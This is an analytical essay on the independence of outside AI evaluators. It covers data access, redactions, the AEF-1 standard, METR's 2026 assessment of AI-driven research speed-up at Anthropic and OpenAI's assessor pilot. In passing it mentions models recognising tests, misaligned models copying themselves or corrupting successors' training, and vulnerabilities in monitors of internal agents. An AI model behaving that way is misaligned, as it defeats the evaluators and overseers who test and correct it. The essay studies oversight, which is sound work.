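# Exclusive data access and the independence of third-party AI evaluators

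## What outside evaluators of AI need to see, and what makes them independent

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its claims about their safety. Companies also test their own models and publish some of the results, but they have a stake in what those results show. Outside evaluation is meant to provide a verdict from someone without that stake.

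Most of the evidence evaluators need belongs to the company they are evaluating. The company runs the model, stores the records of how people use it, and keeps the internal account of anything that goes wrong, so it also decides which outsiders see what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that companies that share non-public information with outsiders typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

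This kind of access is exclusive, so the only outsiders who see the evidence are those the company chose. Without such access, no outsiders would see it. How much the company's choice damages the evaluators' independence depends on the details of the arrangement.

### Who the evaluators are

Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models at a company's invitation. In 2026 some of them began to work as embedded evaluators, spending weeks or months inside a company and using its internal systems. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which they meter model use). The common description of such evaluators as hired is therefore only loosely right.

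Auditors, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, would go further by verifying a company's claims and judging the whole organisation against standards, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Much of this is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they considered the top two not yet feasible.

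Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI believes one strength of outside evaluators is that they can choose which risks to test for. It also considers the science of evaluation too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

Academics mostly evaluate AI models without an invitation from the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop where experts called for legal protections for third-party evaluation.

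The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's own results, adding an independent method, and supplementing its expertise. The Forum's members arrange such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

### Six kinds of data

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. An evaluator with white-box access can also inspect and alter the model's internals. Neither kind of access includes the company's records of what happened outside the test.

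| Data | What it consists of | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The answers and actions a model produces for inputs the evaluator chooses | Does the model give a stranger working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network? |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from ordinary users | When the model refused, had it just written that the request looked like a test? |
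| Model internals | The weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the values the model computes as it works); in a wider sense, training records and intermediate versions too | Does the good behaviour persist when the evaluator suppresses the internal signs that the model has recognised a test? |
| Checkpoints | Saved versions of the model from different points in its training | Did a dangerous behaviour appear in a version that staff were already using, months before release? |
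| Usage logs | Records of what people and software ask a deployed model to do, and what it answers | How many users asked about suicide last month, and what did they get back? |
| Incident data | Logs and internal records of a case in which a system caused or nearly caused harm | Which safeguard failed first, and how long did it take a person to notice? |

Outputs are the easiest to get, and an evaluator can learn a great deal from them, but a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. The chain of thought sometimes shows this, although a model may not write down everything that shapes its answer. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can intervene on them directly and see whether the behaviour changes.

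Until recently, external evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while staff are already using a model internally. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo's example is a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which arose too early in development for any test of the final version to catch. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. The argument about timing still holds, since a test in the last week before release cannot detect what a different version did months earlier.

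Testing cannot recreate usage logs or incident records, unlike the rest of what evaluators need. An evaluator with complete white-box access could run experiments for a year and still not know how many people asked the deployed model for something dangerous, or what happened when a safeguard failed. The company holds the records of those events.

Evaluators need information about the company as well as its model. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on procedures as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have staff interviews, governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power.

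### Four restrictions that people run together

People who complain that AI companies are "closed" usually treat four restrictions as one. The restrictions often occur together, but they cause different kinds of damage, and a company can lift one while keeping the others.

A company may give access to only a few outside parties, and it can have a good reason, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. But if only one organisation sees the evidence, no other can repeat the work to check its findings, even if that organisation is free to publish them.

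Paywalled access is open to anyone who can pay, whatever their opinions, so it does less to favour friendly evaluators, but it can shut out a great many researchers. It also costs some users more than others. Adan and colleagues cite work showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same amount of useful output, and that exchange-rate swings against the dollar make this worse.

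A company's power to withdraw access affects an evaluator's work before publication, even if nobody makes a threat. Adan and colleagues write that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. It is hard to say how large this effect is in AI evaluation, because findings that evaluators never pursued leave no trace. A developer loses this power over a model when it publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back from people who have copied them. In early 2025, METR assessed two such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

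Finally, the company may control publication, most often through a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

An evaluator who tests a model on the company's servers may reveal the test questions to the company, which can then prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore treats the evaluator's privacy from the company as a condition of trusting the result, and notes that research on access has mostly focused on the company's security.

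### Five questions about an arrangement

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and to keep assessing over time. An outsider can check these conditions by looking up the answers to five questions, which apply equally well to drug trials, company audits and AI models.

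1. Who chooses the evaluator? Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the complaint that safety claims about AI "rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given METR's uninvited tests of DeepSeek, but for anything that needs non-public data it is close to the truth. A company that chooses can pass over the evaluator it fears.

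2. Who pays? Money can come from the company, from philanthropy or from the state, and payment in kind counts too. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. This would loosen the tie between an evaluator and the particular company under test, while leaving evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole.

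3. Who can end the access? Adan and colleagues make a useful distinction here. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it runs, but free credits from a provider only as partly so, since the provider can withdraw them.

4. Who controls publication? This covers redaction, delay, and any right to approve the text. It also covers who receives the full version: Brundage and colleagues would let the public see a summarised or redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets everything.

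5. Can anyone else check the result? At the least, readers need to know what the evaluator could see. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured format for reporting this alongside the findings, and a Canadian government department, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends publishing enough for others to replicate the evaluation where feasible.

The fifth matters more in AI than it might elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted. AI evaluators often have to use judgement where a financial auditor could apply accounting rules, and outsiders can assess that judgement only if they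 see the evidence behind it.

Taking part in an evaluation does not settle these questions. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenyan staff running the models, but they add that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

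### AEF-1 and the open letter of September 2026

Evaluators have written their own standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025 through the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, Transluce, SecureBio and a Princeton group that tests AI agents among the Forum's founding members. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

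AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to model internals, as well as enough computing power for exploratory testing and enough time to be thorough. The evaluator, not the company, decides the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. The company must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard comes with a checklist so that readers can see which conditions an evaluation met.

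In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the standard's checklist question on employment because it covers only staff who work for the company under test or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who resigned last month or has a job offer pending would pass. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in a METR report evaluating OpenAI, although the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the earlier job. The standard also bars only the company under test from controlling the evaluator. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held.

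A conscientious evaluator could declare all of this under AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts, and the Forum could close the gaps in the checklist by borrowing a sentence or two from medical journals. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and disclosing this does little to help because nearly every invited evaluator would have to disclose the same thing. Adan and colleagues also note that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to carry out an assessment, so it cannot help evaluators who lack that access.

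The Forum returned to the subject on 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedding outside evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in AI research. (Others lead the organisations that would do the embedding.) It has five conditions:

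1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and should let them report where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
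4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive such findings.
5. Access should match that of the company's own senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including the same tools and offices and private conversations with employees, with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

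This goes well beyond AEF-1 on access, since AEF-1's minimum is the ability to send queries, but it leaves some of the five questions open. The company still chooses its evaluators, and it may pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Intellectual property is a broad ground for redaction, and the exception for customers' data applies directly to usage logs. The condition on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding but not the easiest form of retaliation, which is to invite a different evaluator next time. The signatories want embedding alongside greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers.

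### Depth against independence: a worked example

Deep access can conflict with an evaluator's independence, because the company that grants the access gains power over the evaluator. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much can be at stake.

Suppose that evaluators report on 1,000 models, of which one in five, or 200, is unsafe. A safe model gets a favourable report 90% of the time, so 720 of the 800 safe models come out well and 80 are false alarms. (Better access would probably reduce false alarms too, but it is simpler to hold them fixed.)

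With shallow access, an evaluator catches 50% of the 200 unsafe models and gives the other 100 favourable reports, so about 12% of the 820 favourable reports are wrong (100 ÷ 820). With deep access, the evaluator catches 95% of the unsafe models and misses 10, so about 1.4% of the 730 favourable reports are wrong (10 ÷ 730).

Now suppose half of all unfavourable findings from deep access are softened into favourable ones, either because the company edits the report or because the evaluator wants to be asked back. There were 270 such findings, 190 correct and 80 false alarms. Softening half of each group gives favourable reports to 95 more unsafe models and 40 more safe ones.

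| | Unsafe models with a favourable report | Safe models with a favourable report | Chance that a favourably reported model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow access | 100 | 720 | 100 ÷ 820 = 12.2% |
| Deep access | 10 | 720 | 10 ÷ 730 = 1.4% |
| Deep access, half of unfavourable findings softened | 10 + 95 = 105 | 720 + 40 = 760 | 105 ÷ 865 = 12.1% |

For someone reading a favourable report, the softening cancels the whole benefit of deep access. Softening only a tenth of the unfavourable findings would still raise the chance to 29 ÷ 757, or 3.8%, nearly three times the figure without softening. But a company's comments on a draft can also improve it. If the company got all 80 false alarms corrected and changed nothing else, the chance would fall slightly, to 10 ÷ 810, or 1.2%. This is why Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors,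 with safeguards against influence on the conclusions.

Shallow access and softened deep access both give 12%, but softened deep access is worse for a reader who does not know about the softening. A reader who is told only that access was deep will believe the figure is 1.4%, which is too low by a factor of almost nine, while one who knows that access was shallow will correctly believe it is 12%.

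Telling readers that evaluators soften half of their unfavourable findings lets them correctly estimate that 12% of the models with favourable reports are unsafe. But they cannot tell the 105 unsafe models from the 760 safe ones, so they still lose the information that deep access produced. Telling them which reports were softened is far better. Readers can then separate the 135 softened reports, where 95 of the models (about 70%) are unsafe, from the other 730 favourable reports, where the unsafe share returns to 1.4%. This preserves all the information from the original findings, even though the company got its wording.

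That remedy works only for identifiable changes. An evaluator can mark a passage that the company removed, but has no change to mark if it softened the finding on its own before the company saw a draft.

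## METR's assessment inside Anthropic in 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had shown METR data that AI companies normally keep private, and METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. It is harder to know whether METR also chose to hold back in the hope of being invited again. The best evidence on that is what METR had written about Anthropic over the previous year.

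Access for outside evaluators is unusually valuable on this subject. If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, AI progress could outpace safeguards. The first signs would appear in models that a company uses internally but has not released, which outsiders cannot test unless the company gives them access.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of work for one person. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment, but it did use free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

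METR called the access "unprecedented". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which is longer than Bot Mutiny's. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR's list includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied for them.

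Anthropic also narrowed the assessment's scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, the evaluator decides the scope. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, but a company with this power could use it to stop a check that is going badly. Readers know about this cancellation because METR disclosed it.

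### How much faster

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace seen from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task is one that someone can state clearly and grade, such as a programming problem with tests. How far the gains carry over to more open-ended work is uncertain.

The main published evidence is AECI, a benchmark index that combines results from many tests into one score. It is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means one year of recent progress equals about two years at the old pace.

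| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence it saw | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of tasks is assumed to be distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1, which would be unremarkable, to 2.9, which would be alarming, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

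METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate, though someone looking only at public models could still argue this. METR could also date each model by when most Anthropic employees got it, which an outsider watching public launches would not know.

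The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR's decision about how much weight to give all this rested partly on material that nobody outside can see.

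### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also say whether a finding depended significantly on redacted material.

METR quoted Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did not endorse this explanation. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

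METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The public therefore got a fair amount of evidence about the past year and much less about the next one. A benchmark trend shows that progress has sped up. Whether it will keep speeding up depends on what might slow it down, and Anthropic removed the details of that, among other things. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He complains that the analysis behind this conclusion is missing.

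The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might have reached a different number from the same data. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR's remark about multiple interpretations is a reason for caution.

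In the invented example of the 1,000 models, labelling the softened reports restored all the lost information, because each label revealed that the original finding had been unfavourable. METR's labels reveal less, because they identify which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but readers must still trust METR's account of what that evidence showed. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

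### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it makes its case for how dangerous its models are. METR reviewed part of the August 2026 report alongside its own assessment. It had access to a private version of the report, so it could compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's public message at the time, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private report was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private report's figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. It suggested that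 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" has no reason to think the figure is 1.97 rather than, say, 1.4. An evaluator with only the public report could not have caught this. Anthropic had redaction rights over this review too, so it presumably allowed the comparison to be published.

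In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on colleagues' work, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy seemed to have been crossed already.

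### Whether access softened METR's earlier reviews

By then METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. If wanting to keep its access had made METR lenient, the earlier reviews would probably show it.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR said at the time that its review practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

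In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR could comment on each of five redactions and mostly accepted them. In a companion review of an earlier version, METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low*, a machine-written summary, lists two main worries: the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessments, and some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

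This was probably not just politeness, since METR was much harsher in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) replied that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff members about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Finally, it complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which METR spent the following autumn investigating.

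METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. It recommended the original to readers, which suggests that it was not trying to please Anthropic.

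METR was also willing to find fault with Anthropic's security. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's record therefore does not look like that of a captured reviewer. The more worrying pattern is that METR kept criticising Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low. This could be because the risk really was low, or because METR felt free to dispute Anthropic's arguments but was reluctant to dispute its conclusions. The reviews are not enough to establish which explanation is right, but the November finding about the early warning threshold counts against the second, because there METR disputed where Anthropic stood under its own policy.

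In the risk report covered by METR's May review, Anthropic summarised its internal evidence instead of including it and redacting it, so METR had no specific redactions to comment on. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate, which is a gap in the review. A right to comment on redactions is of little use if a company never includes the sensitive material in the document.

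Another METR project also depended heavily on the companies being assessed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against them. According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, with access to their chains of thought, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

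Companies could therefore withhold evidence in both projects, but the public lost little as a result in the earlier one. The November assessment examined how Anthropic improves its models, which is what its competitors would most like to know. More access of that kind leads to more redaction, so an evaluator that investigates further may be able to publish less.

### Ties, staffing and the power to end access

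Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay appeared in September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges has four objections.

Gyges considers METR's social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

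Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges doubts that more than a few of METR's staff work on evaluation.

The financial objection is partly that free tokens are worth money, even if METR would never resell them. Gyges also traces METR's funding back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation METR split off from. Gyges concedes that METR has since mostly cut that tie, but it received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

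Finally, Anthropic can send METR away whenever it likes, which no bank can do to its regulator.

METR's published policies address some of this. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. It lists a wide range of donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It also commits to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably survive the loss of any one donor. METR does depend modestly on the tokens, since it uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for testing the company that gave them.

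METR followed its disclosure rule in the November assessment by disclosing that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bak-Coleman faulted the AEF-1 checklist for missing this kind of tie. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, but it does not address friendships, and METR does not claim that it does.

The poker joke about METR's staffing is unfair, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff. But whether Gyges's larger point holds depends on what METR is expected to do. Two and a half people were enough to show that Anthropic's public wording understated its private estimate. They could not have checked whether thousands of employees were following the company's safety rules, which is closer to what Amodei had promised. METR has claimed less for its role than its admirers have. In *Clarifying METR's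 auditing role*, it denied ever meaning to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

Gyges puts the power to end access last among its four objections, almost as an afterthought. After the November assessment, it looks like the best of the four. Anthropic could refuse requests, cancelled a check, and decided what readers would see. METR noted in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, to its credit, but an evaluator should not have to risk its access to report that evidence is missing.

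Anthropic widened METR's access during the assessment, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, under a headline saying the company would be unable to silence them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right, and the assessment illustrated this three weeks later, when METR published its conclusion but most of the best evidence for it stayed inside the company.

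### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that a trusted evaluator's verdict cannot replace the evidence while AI evaluation has no settled methods. The November assessment fits this argument well, because reasonable choices of method moved the benchmark estimate from 1.1 to 2.9 and METR's own team was not unanimous. Making METR more independent would not have resolved these differences, though letting more people examine the evidence might have.

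In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defends withholding some information from publication because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the November redactions on similar grounds. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

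The argument has some force, because anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly has good reason not to publish methods for speeding it up. But the same argument could justify redacting almost anything that gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company. The open letter of September 2026 asks for a time limit on redactions, which would help because research methods lose their commercial value as competitors catch up.

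Instead of publishing the full text, a company could show it to a second evaluator or a public body under a duty of confidentiality. The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tested whether Anthropic would do something similar. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, citing its sensitivity (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

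White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This offers some reassurance to readers who fear that METR exaggerated, but not to those who suspect that both organizations understate the acceleration, who would need the redacted pages to check. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if there could be no assessment without them, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would take away Anthropic's choice over who sees the evidence, but it would not make the evidence public.

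### Accenture and the other evaluators

Bringing in more evaluators would also reduce the reliance on METR's judgement. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and with the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Of these, the November assessment most obviously lacks repeatable tests.

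Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit for this policy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership in which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

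Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that this is an advantage because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. But it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in its clients' confidence in AI, and a damning report on a leading model would hurt that business. The open letter would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with a frontier AI company. METR's ties to Anthropic are mostly friendships, free tokens and indirect links through donors. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, with a billion dollars expected from each side, is a much more direct tie, and Accenture would have more to lose than its access if the relationship deteriorated.

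## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The pilot gives them much less than that, though more than OpenAI had usually given outsiders before. At least two of the four secured the right to tell the public what they could not see, and within three weeks one of them had publicly complained about its access.

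### What the companies promised in September

Altman made his promise on 12 September in response to Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the promise as "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitments that month as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Without that breadth, a company could keep its word by giving evaluators access only to its tests of finished models.

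"Employee-like" access has no agreed meaning. Employees of an AI company have different levels of access, and a new marketing hire's access would be of little use to an assessor. (The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter avoids this problem by naming senior risk assessors as the comparison.) But whatever their level of access, employees can usually message colleagues with questions without getting permission first.

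The second promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement among six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, and says the audits would be both external and internal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering giving the agreement legal force, but as signed it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

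Altman's pledge was about how much outsiders would see, while the Accord was about having outside audits at all. Mowshowitz considers the pledge much stronger, and notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the Accord without mentioning the pledge. He thinks the pilot plausibly does fulfil the Accord, but it does not fulfil the pledge.

### Testing the company's own claims

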